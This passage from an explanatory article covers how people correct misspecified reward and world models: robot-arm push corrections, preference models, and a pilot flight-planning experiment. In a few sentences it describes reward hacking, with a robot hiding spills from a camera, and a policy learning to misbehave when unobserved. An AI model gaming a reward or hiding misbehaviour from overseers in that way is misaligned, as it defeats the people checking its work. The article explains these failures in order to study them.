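# Human corrections to misspecified reward models and world models

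## What it means to correct a misspecified model

In machine learning and robotics, a reward model scores how good a behaviour is, and a world model predicts what will follow from an action. Machines that plan or learn often rely on one or both, and either can be wrong in ways that further training does not fix. People then have to correct the machine, by taking over the controls, pushing a robot's arm aside, choosing the better of two answers or explaining what went wrong. Whether a correction works depends on the kind of error and on how the machine uses the correction.

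Suppose a household robot is carrying coffee to a woman at a table, and her laptop is somewhere along the way. Researchers have given this task to real robot arms. For each movement the robot could make, its world model predicts where the cup will be a moment later and whether the coffee will spill. Its reward model scores the predicted trip, adding points for arriving and deducting them for spilling or passing over the laptop. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how a planner combines the two. A transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ gives the probability of the next state $s_t$ given the previous state and action, and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$ predicts the reward in each state. The planner generates many action sequences, predicts the trajectory (the run of states and actions) that each would produce, totals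 the reward along it and favours the sequences with the highest totals.

A machine's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. A policy doesn't have to contain a world model, since a network can map camera images directly to arm movements. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that they apply it to video predictors and even to structures inside large policies, but reserves it for models that predict the next state from the current state and an action.

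In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, its reply is the behaviour, and the reward model is usually another language model, converted to output one number for a whole reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such reward models as proxy objectives. A proxy reward is the reward a machine optimises in place of what people want, whether written by an engineer or learned from human judgements. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. For example, if the coffee robot loses points only for spills that the kitchen camera records, it can spill coffee behind the sofa and still get a perfect score. Overoptimisation is a related case in which raising the proxy reward improves performance on the true objective up to a point, then worsens it.

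### Errors that more data does not remove

Suppose half the cups in the house are full to the brim and spill on 20% of trips, while the rest are less full and spill on 2%. A world model with no variable for fill level can learn only one spill rate for all the cups. After 100 trips, its estimate will be around 11%, give or take 3 percentage points. After 10,000 trips, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points because more trips average out the random noise. The estimate will still be around 11%, which is too low for the full cups and too high for the others.

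In statistics, a model is misspecified when the truth lies outside the family of possibilities that the model can represent. That family is its hypothesis space. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive what happens then to maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the data come from a distribution $g$ and the model offers only the distributions $f_\theta$, the estimate converges, under regularity conditions, to the $\theta$ that minimises

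$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\log \frac{g(X)}{f_\theta(X)}\right],$$

a measure of how badly $f_\theta$ stands in for $g$. More data of the same kind brings the estimate closer to the best available wrong answer.

Researchers who study rewards use "misspecified" more broadly. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match what its designer actually prefers. In this sense, misspecification is any systematic error built into a model's form, data or assumptions. It helps to separate the cases by what is missing.

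The fill level is a missing feature. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour or of the world that a model can refer to. Reward models can lack features too. Many robots score a trajectory as a weighted sum, $r = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots$, where each $\phi$ measures a feature and each $\theta$ sets how much that feature matters. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the example of a robot whose features are the efficiency of its motion, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. No setting of those three weights can express a person's wish to keep the cup away from her body. Bobu and colleagues add that learned features don't rule out this problem, since any model could fail to capture the reason for some human action.

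A wrong weight or probability is a milder fault, because the hypothesis space contains the right value and the data have led the model away from it. The robot may give its laptop feature a tenth of the weight the owner would, because engineers trained it on cups with lids. It may put the chance of slipping at 1% because every practice floor was dry. Human labels can also mislead the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Random disagreement averages out over many labels, but if most labellers favour confidence, hiring more of them only measures that bias more precisely. Different data can correct these errors, such as trials with wet floors and open cups, or labels from people who check the facts.

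The third fault is a wrong assumption about how people give feedback, which can lead to wrong conclusions even when the features and the data are sound. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a robot that watches a shopper buy expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inferring preferences from behaviour, describe Alice, who cares about finishing a paper but puts it off until the last possible day. If a model assumes that people are rational apart from random slips, it counts each day of waiting as more evidence that she does not care, so extra data can make its error worse.

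Every model in common use is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is far more complex than any of the field's standard models of it. How much this matters is less settled. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the person can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but it also gives assumptions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error.

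### What each form of correction carries

A correction is human input meant to change a machine's behaviour or prediction because it is wrong. Forms of correction vary widely in how much information they convey.

The bluntest correction is an override, which replaces one output and leaves the model unchanged. For example, when a robot is carrying a cup, a woman might take the cup out of its gripper or hit the off switch. Her act shows that stopping was better than carrying on, but not why. Unless the robot uses that information, it will take the same route tomorrow.

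A physical push conveys a direction, a distance and a moment, but to learn from it the robot has to work out which whole trajectory the person wanted. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe one way to do this. The robot smoothly bends its planned trajectory to pass through the point it was pushed to, keeping both ends in place. It then treats the bent trajectory as better than those that other pushes would have produced.

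In a comparison, the person sees two trips and picks the better one, which provides a single bit of information. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer rules out the weightings on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. The answer provides no information about what the two trips have in common. For example, if both end at the table, the answer doesn't show whether reaching the table matters.

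A sketched reward curve gives more detailed feedback. The person watches a recording of the trip and draws a line that rises while things go well and falls when they go badly. The line records the size and timing of each change, so a dip at the fourth second indicates that something went wrong then, but not what caused it. The method also depends on the person drawing to a consistent scale.

Only a spoken correction can directly state its cause, even when the model has no feature for that cause. The difficulty is working out which trajectories the sentence allows. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could literally satisfy by never moving. The robot can reach the sensible reading by considering what else the speaker could have said. If she had wanted it to stay put, she would have told it to.

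The same form of correction can be either an override or a change to the model. A push on a robot's arm is an override if the arm yields and then returns to its old plan, and a change to the model if the robot revises its weights. Jeon and colleagues found that most earlier work on physical corrections used them to change the robot's trajectory but not its reward function. They argue that even an emergency stop should count as evidence about the reward, since it compares the route the robot was about to take with the same route cut short.

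### From choices to scores

To turn a choice into a number, a machine needs an assumption about how people choose. For comparisons, the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If options $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

If the route around the laptop has a score of 2 and the route over it has a score of 1, the model predicts that the woman will pick the route around it 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training starts with the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The formula allows for occasional mistakes, but a consistent bias among the people choosing will distort the scores.

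The noisily rational model extends the idea to any list of options. It assumes that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably she chooses well. With two options and $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. Say the woman can leave the arm alone, push it 10 cm away from the laptop or push it 20 cm, and that these are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her. At $\beta = 1$ the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, a third each; at $\beta = 5$ she makes the 20 cm push more than 99% of the time.

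The robot cannot observe how much she values each push, so it infers this using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts by assigning 50% probability to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, she cares about the laptop, with the values just given. Under the second, she is indifferent and chooses each option with probability one third. A 20 cm push raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 67%.

Now suppose her short reach limits her to 10 cm, but the robot's software still lists 20 cm among her options. She pushes 10 cm. Under the robot's list, that choice has probability 24% if she cares and 33% if she does not, so the robot's probability that she cares falls to 42%. Ten such pushes lower it to about 4%. With the correct list of two options, the same ten pushes would have raised it to 98%.

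Freedman and colleagues show that a wrong list can lead a robot to conclude the opposite of the truth, though they also prove that the harm averages out to zero under certain symmetric conditions. The fault is easy to handle when a person does something the list does not contain, because the robot can then detect it and fall back on some safe behaviour. In the example above, the robot has no such sign that its list is wrong.

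### Four conditions for a repair

A correction repairs the model, rather than just fixing a single mistake, when four conditions hold. The person must notice the error, the feedback channel must be able to convey the correction, the model must be able to represent it, and the repair must still hold when the machine optimises again.

Errors are hard to notice, especially in world models. The woman at the table sees what the robot does but not what it predicted, so she won't correct a bad prediction that happens to produce a good route. With reward models, the danger is that the machine's success depends on what people overlook, as with the coffee behind the sofa.

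The channel is the form of input she can give the robot, and it limits what she can express. If the robot asks her to choose between two routes that both cross the laptop, she cannot reject both. If she has only an off switch, she cannot tell the robot to slow down.

The missing feature limits how the robot can represent a correction. If the robot has no measure of distance from the person's body, it has to interpret a push away from her body as evidence about something else, perhaps the table or the laptop, or dismiss it as clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can confuse misspecification with slight noise in this way. The more expressive the hypothesis space, the more easily some wrong hypothesis explains any single correction, and only many varied corrections show that no hypothesis explains them all.

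The last condition concerns what happens after the update, when the planner again searches every route for the highest score on the new reward model. If the correction only raised the penalty for crossing the laptop, the highest-scoring route may now pass over her phone. Ngo and colleagues point out that when a reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make the result worse, because the machine plans more capably towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a policy penalised only when someone catches it may learn to misbehave unnoticed. One remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training on the mistakes that each new version of the policy makes, but this requires the person to notice the errors again in each version.

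## Pilots and dispatchers working with an incomplete flight planner

The simplest way to use a flawed model is to have a person decide whether to accept each of the machine's proposals. If the person reliably catches the bad ones, nobody has to fix the model. Engineers call this keeping a person "in the loop". Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, calls it the typical "safety valve" for brittle systems, which work in the situations their designers foresaw and fail in others.

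According to Smith, a system can be brittle because its designers failed to anticipate a situation, misjudged how the system would behave in it, made a mistake in building the system, or knowingly used an oversimplified model to save time and money. A person with years of experience may know what the designers left out. But Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, argue against treating "keep the person in the loop" as a general design rule, noting that people are fallible and slow too. Keeping a person in the loop only helps if that person catches the particular errors the machine makes.

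In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the knowledge an operator needs to step in, because people who rarely do a task get worse at it. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians diagnosing equipment faults with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules its designers wrote. The technicians' role was mainly to gather data for the program, but those who kept working on the diagnosis themselves coped better when the program went wrong.

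### What the planner left out

The best-documented test of the idea comes from airline flight planning. When storms move, airports close or passengers fall ill, the crew, air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground, often have to change a flight's route in the air. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how 30 airline pilots changed routes with a program called the Flight Planning Testbed.

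One screen showed a map with the possible routes, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the fuel, flying time and turbulence for up to four routes. When a pilot proposed a route, the program calculated the best altitudes, the arrival time and the fuel left on landing. Two of the three versions could also search for the shortest route that stayed within set limits on turbulence and precipitation.

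The planner therefore had a world model, which predicted where the aircraft and the storms would be, and a proxy reward, which favoured short routes within the limits. Its flaw was that it treated the predicted weather as certain, so it counted a route that barely missed a storm as just as safe as one that stayed well clear.

Suppose errors in forecasts of a storm's edge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 miles. The storm then has about a 31% chance of reaching a route 10 miles from its forecast edge, and about a 2% chance of reaching one 40 miles away. A planner that treats the forecast as exact sets both chances to zero and picks the shorter route. The size of the forecast error is a feature missing from the model, like the fill level of the coffee cups.

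Pilots do question forecasts. One pilot quoted by Smith and McCoy asked, "Where did this idea of the forecast come from and how reliable is it?"

### Three versions of the same tool

Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions.

With the sketching version, pilots had to find a route themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in the details but never proposed a route.

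The on-request version added the route search. Pilots could set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them, or still sketch their own.

The automatic version had all of these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original one. By default, it searched for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation.

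The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours on commercial aircraft. After about an hour and a half of training, each worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. The researchers had chosen the third flight because the planner's suggestion for it was poor.

### How a suggestion changed what pilots looked at

The first flight, from Portland, ran into a line of thunderstorms. All 30 pilots went around it to the north. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with the on-request or automatic version took the computer's route, which turned south close behind the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed further north. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

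The pilots' spoken comments help explain this. A pilot who sketched his route had to choose it one leg at a time. When deciding at one navigation point whether to turn towards the destination or carry on past the storm, he zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast thunderstorms. That made him consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the alternative airways, and decided it looked fine.

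It did no harm on this flight, because all of the routes were reasonable. The researchers admit that they made the same oversight. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't realised that this would affect the Portland flight.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was harder. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its default limits, the planner suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. A western route was better, although it had some moderate turbulence towards the end. When pilots relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the planner suggested going west.

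| Version | Took the computer's route on the Portland flight | Explored more than one direction on the Cheyenne flight | Took the poor eastern route on the Cheyenne flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On-request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply accepting whatever appeared on the screen. Four still ended up on the worst route.

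Several of them chose the eastern route in the same way. They saw the computer's eastern suggestion, worked out a western alternative, and then noticed moderate turbulence in the last third of the western route. They rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the eastern route, without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects, which means discarding an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing everything that matters.

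These pilots knew enough to see the problem. According to Smith and McCoy, the four who took the eastern route with the automatic version concluded in the debriefing that the route was a very poor choice. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation, because the term does not describe how the pilots went wrong.

Bainbridge's concern about fading skills doesn't explain the result either, because these were experienced pilots who had only just started using the tool. The researchers also found no apparent link between flying experience and performance. A three-hour experiment cannot show how years of accepting the tool's suggestions would affect pilots' skills.

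### How strong the evidence is

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the pilot experiment written for NASA, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, which is a comparison of four pilots with one. If the design had made no difference and five of those twenty pilots would have taken the eastern route anyway, a random split would put at least four of the five in the same group about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

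The figure for the on-request version is even less reliable. In Smith and McCoy's interim results, none of the nine pilots they counted in that group had taken the poor route, but the final figure was three out of ten. One more pilot cannot account for that change, so the researchers must have reclassified some of the choices, and the later paper does not explain how.

The Portland result is firmer and shows that a suggestion can stop pilots from thinking about uncertainty in the forecast. The Cheyenne flight shows how that can lead to a bad decision, but the groups were too small to establish how often it does.

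*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith's 1997 paper draws on the results from both pilots and dispatchers. It concludes that a recommendation that appears early in a person's own evaluation affects how they assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. A poor recommendation can push them strongly towards a poor decision.

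Layton and colleagues suggest that pilots could check the routes dispatchers propose, or dispatchers could check the pilots' routes. But if both have already seen the same suggestion from the computer, they may well overlook the same problem.

### When people do make up for the model

Most of the pilots avoided the eastern route, including six of the ten to whom the computer had automatically suggested it. One pilot with the on-request version asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation and got the eastern one. He then returned to the weather display, sketched two western routes and spent a long time comparing them with the storms' movement. He chose one of them, knowing he might have to change it later. He had treated the planner's suggestion as one option among several and checked what its model left out.

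Sketching pilots had to look closely at the map to finish a route, which made that kind of check more likely but did not guarantee it. The only one who took the poor route did so without any suggestion. He picked each leg by asking which nearby point was further from the storms, and never compared going east with going west. Afterwards he too said the western route was clearly better.

Working without suggestions also led some pilots to choose less efficient routes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass north or south of the storms. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map, so they did not know they would face strong headwinds. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went around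 the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better western route required.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 route changes resemble the Cheyenne flight and the other 95 resemble the Oakland one. At the rates in the experiment, pilots with automatic suggestions would choose the dangerous kind of route about twice in 100 changes and would never take the slow route south. Sketching pilots would choose the dangerous kind about once in 200 changes, but they would take the slow route 38 times in every 100. Which version is better depends on two things the experiment didn't measure: how much worse it is to fly between two thunderstorms than to arrive eight minutes late, and how often the planner's forecasts fail.

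Evidence from real airlines is harder to interpret. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines tested a route-planning program called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, and that dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. The dispatchers were clearly willing to reject suggestions, which is necessary for catching the program's errors. But the acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the bad ones, because accepting about a third at random would have produced the same figure.

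Designers can make good judgement easier. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also warn that pilots may fixate on the options they are given and miss a better one. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares recommendations with a system that helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, even when nothing is wrong, and avoids recommending a decision so as not to bias them.

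### What an override leaves behind

Rejecting the eastern route made a pilot's own flight safer but did not correct the planner, so the next pilot to meet the same weather would have had to notice the problem again.

Relaxing the limits on turbulence and precipitation went a little further, because it changed the planner's search criteria. On the Cheyenne flight, this produced the better western route. But the planner still treated the forecast as certain, and its choice did not account for the risk that made the eastern route dangerous. With a different pattern of storms, the relaxed limits could just as easily have produced a route through another narrow gap.

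One difficulty with training a planner on the routes that people accept and reject is that the planner's suggestions can influence those decisions. Suppose engineers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to pilots' choices between the eastern route and the alternatives on the Cheyenne flight. With the sketching version, where one pilot in ten went east, the eastern route would score 2.2 points below the alternatives. With the automatic version, where four in ten did, it would score only 0.4 points below, even though the route and the weather were the same. Most of the apparent improvement would come from the planner's own suggestion. People who rate the answers of language models can be similarly misled by a persuasive wrong answer.

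Pilots may also reject a route for reasons other than a mistake by the planner. On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the planner suggested passing north of a single storm near Dallas. The storm was drifting north-east, and ten of the 30 pilots went south instead. Their route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, which they thought was worth it to stay clear of the storm. Others preferred to save the time and fuel. Layton and colleagues see no objective way to say who was right. A log of the routes would record that ten pilots went south, but not whether they distrusted the forecast or cared more about safety than about fuel. Distrust of the forecast would be a reason to change the world model, while a greater concern for safety would be a reason to change the reward.

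This planner could not represent the possibility of two storms merging contrary to the forecast, so a pilot could not have repaired it from the cockpit, even by explaining exactly what was wrong. Layton and colleagues suggest that designers could make the planner more cautious by having it warn pilots about routes too close to a developing storm or by stopping it from suggesting such routes.

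## A robot arm corrected by hand

Pushing a robot arm has traditionally left the robot's planning unchanged, just as a pilot who rejected a route left the flight planner unchanged. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrong. The paper therefore treats the push as evidence about what the person wants.

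### How a push changes the weights

These robots give every trajectory a cost and choose the one with the lowest. The cost is a weighted sum of features, like the reward models of other robots but with the sign reversed, so a larger weight makes the robot more strongly prefer trajectories that keep that feature low. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that Bajcsy and co-authors proposed in 2017 for turning a push into new weights.

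When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned trajectory $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push to get a corrected trajectory $\xi_H$. It then adds up each feature along both trajectories, which gives the totals $\Phi(\xi_R)$ and $\Phi(\xi_H)$. The new weights $\theta'$ should make the corrected trajectory cheap compared with the planned one. They should also stay close to the current weights $\theta$, since one push is limited evidence. The robot therefore minimises

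$$\theta' \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

Each weight moves in proportion to the change in its feature, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The robot then replans its trajectory with the new weights, often while the person is still pushing, so she can let go when she feels the arm change course.

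### A wrong lesson from one push

Suppose the woman at the table thinks the robot is carrying the coffee too close to her body. The robot has a feature for the length of its route and one for closeness to the laptop, but none for closeness to people. The laptop feature adds up how far the cup is inside a 40 cm circle around the laptop at five moments of the trip. She pushes the cup 20 cm away from herself, which also moves it 10 cm further from the laptop.

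| Moment in the trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance from the laptop (cm) | 60 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 60 | |
| Planned distance inside the circle (cm) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Distance from the laptop after the push (cm) | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | |
| Distance inside the circle after the push (cm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The laptop feature has fallen by 0.20 m. The route has also become about 0.08 m longer, but some versions of the rule update only the weight of the feature that changed most. If the laptop weight was 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, the new weight is 0.2 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.6. The robot has tripled its penalty for approaching the laptop but has learned nothing about the woman's body.

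The next day the laptop is on the other side of the route, away from her. The direct route is 1.00 m long, and 0.20 m of it is again inside the circle. A detour that avoids the circle is 1.08 m long and bends towards her. If each metre of route adds 1 point of penalty, the direct route has a penalty of 1.04 under the old weights and the detour has 1.08, so the robot would have gone straight. Under the new weights the direct route's penalty is 1.12, so the robot takes the detour and comes closer to her, even though she had pushed it away.

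Bobu and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a robot that cannot represent distance from people. A woman pushes the arm away from her, the robot detects a change in the cup's height above the table, and it learns to carry the cup lower.

### Doubting every hypothesis at once

The update rule assumes that some setting of the weights explains the push. Keeping a probability for every possible setting does not remove this assumption, because those probabilities only compare the settings with one another. If all the settings are wrong, one can still have a much higher probability than the rest.

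The remedy uses $\beta$, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational model, which engineers usually fix in advance. In their 2020 paper on misspecified hypothesis spaces, Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it jointly with the weights. After seeing a trajectory $x$ that a person has demonstrated, the robot updates its belief $b$ about both:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta).$$

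For example, the robot might be considering ten trajectories, where the demonstrated one has a cost 1 point higher than each of the other nine under every setting of the weights. If $\beta$ is 5, the probability of her choice under the model is below 0.1%. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random and the probability is 10%. The demonstration therefore shifts the robot's belief strongly towards low $\beta$, whatever the weights. A low $\beta$ under every setting is a sign that none of them fits, and Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's "situational confidence". The robot has to compare weights of the same overall size, because doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave every prediction the same.

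For demonstrations, the researchers could afford to check 19 settings of the weights against nine values of $\beta$. That would be too slow during a push, so for physical corrections they estimate $\beta$ from the person's effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}.$$

Here $u$ is the push she made, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push. If she wanted to change one of those features, her push would probably have been close to $u^*$.

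In the coffee example, suppose she needs 1 newton of force for each centimetre. She used 20 newtons, but 10 newtons directly away from the laptop would have had the same effect on the laptop feature. On a flat table top, where $k$ is 2, $\hat\beta$ is 1/300, or about 0.003. If she had wanted to protect the laptop and pushed almost directly away from it, using 10.5 newtons, $\hat\beta$ would have been about 0.1, or about 29 times as high.

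These numbers mean little in isolation. The researchers therefore recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and measured how $\hat\beta$ was distributed when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. The robot uses those distributions to work out the probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, and multiplies the update by it:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

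If $p$ is 5%, the laptop weight rises from 0.2 to 0.22 instead of 0.6. The next day the direct route costs 1.044, still less than the detour, so the robot does not swerve towards her. But it hasn't learned to keep away from her either, and she may have to push it again.

Scaling down the update is only one possible response to low confidence. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what she meant. An assistive robot could discard the correction and carry on, but the person may well be right.

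### Tests with people

To test whether $\hat\beta$ differs between pushes the robot's model can explain and pushes it can't, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Each participant pushed once per run to correct the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person or its tilt. The arm did not learn during the trials. Afterwards the researchers recalculated $\hat\beta$ with different features in the robot's model, so the model could explain the same push in one calculation but not in another.

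$\hat\beta$ was significantly higher on average when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). This difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in $\hat\beta$, so a single push may be weak evidence. Some people also pushed less precisely than others, which made their corrections look poorly explained even when the robot had the right feature. Pushes the robot could not explain still changed its known features noticeably, so the original update rule would have learned something false from them.

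The researchers then ran a study with 12 participants who had never used the robot, and this time the robot did learn. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant tried both the original rule and the scaled-down one without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the desired trajectory before each task so that everyone was aiming for the same thing.

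The main measure was regret, the gap in feature values between the trajectory the robot followed and the desired one. The scaled-down rule led to significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was present (p = 0.9991). A study of 12 people can't prove that the two rules are equally good when the feature is present, but there was no sign that the extra caution slowed useful learning.

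Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the scaled-down rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). These results make sense because the method mostly prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing.

To calibrate the method, the researchers had to collect pushes with known purposes, a step they could not automate. They tested the method only on simple movements with a handful of features.

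### When the wrong feature fits

The coffee robot avoided a mistake because the woman pushed at an angle to the laptop. If the laptop had been directly between her and the cup, the most direct push away from her would also have been the most direct one away from the laptop. The effort calculation would have given a very high $\hat\beta$, and the robot would have confidently learned to avoid the laptop.

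Bobu and colleagues report a case like this from an experiment with full demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, something the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly inferred that its features explained all the demonstrations poorly. From another, some participants' routes also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot attributed those routes to avoiding the laptop and assigned a high $\beta$ to that explanation.

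Other participants who started from the same place passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations left the robot with low confidence in every explanation. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people really had been avoiding the laptop. A correlation that is hidden in a single route can therefore become visible when the routes vary.

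The opposite error also occurred. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup near the table, the robot's feature gave the best score to a trajectory that dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. Although the robot had the correct feature, a single demonstration of this kind looked too noisy for it to identify what the person wanted, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to do so. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

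A simple calculation illustrates their worry about richer hypothesis spaces. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 10% chance of fitting a given push by coincidence, and these coincidences are independent. With three such features, the chance that at least one fits is 27%. With 50, it is over 99%. Giving the robot more features reduces the risk that it lacks the right one, but makes it harder to notice when the right one is missing. With three different pushes, the chance that at least one of the 50 features fits them all drops to about 5%.

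### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot detects that a feature is missing, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes asking the person to teach that feature separately. The robot could instead ask for full demonstrations of the task and train a neural network to find the feature in them. But each demonstration reflects everything the person cares about, and the resulting reward may fail in situations far from those she demonstrated.

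When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach it about her body, the woman would place the cup close to her chest and guide it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this in several directions and at different heights. From each trace, the robot learns that the feature is strongest at the start and weakens along the way.

The robot trains a small neural network on pairs of positions from the traces, using the Bradley-Terry model to allow for some mistakes in the order. A trace with ten positions provides 45 ordered pairs. Ten such traces provide 450, plus 90 pairs that train the network to give the starting points values similar to one another, and likewise for the end points. A few minutes of guiding the arm can therefore produce hundreds of training examples.

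The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then learns from the woman's original push, which it couldn't explain before. Suppose the new feature totals 2.4 along the planned trajectory and 1.2 along the corrected one. With $\alpha$ still at 2, its weight rises from 0 to 2.4. The laptop weight stays at 0.2 because the new feature changed most.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with an expert on a real arm and with less experienced users in a simulator. They found that it needed much less human input than learning from demonstrations, and that the learned rewards generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, extends it to cases where the person teaches the robot every feature separately, and then how to combine them.

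When the engineers trained the network on both the positions and the orientations of the arm, it learned accidental correlations between them, so they used only one or the other for each feature. This requires someone to know which type of data matters. Some features are also hard to trace. Showing a robot how to slow down near objects is less straightforward than moving a cup away from a laptop. And the robot requests traces only when its confidence is low, so it would not have requested any from the participants whose routes happened to avoid the laptop.

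### Reading several pushes together

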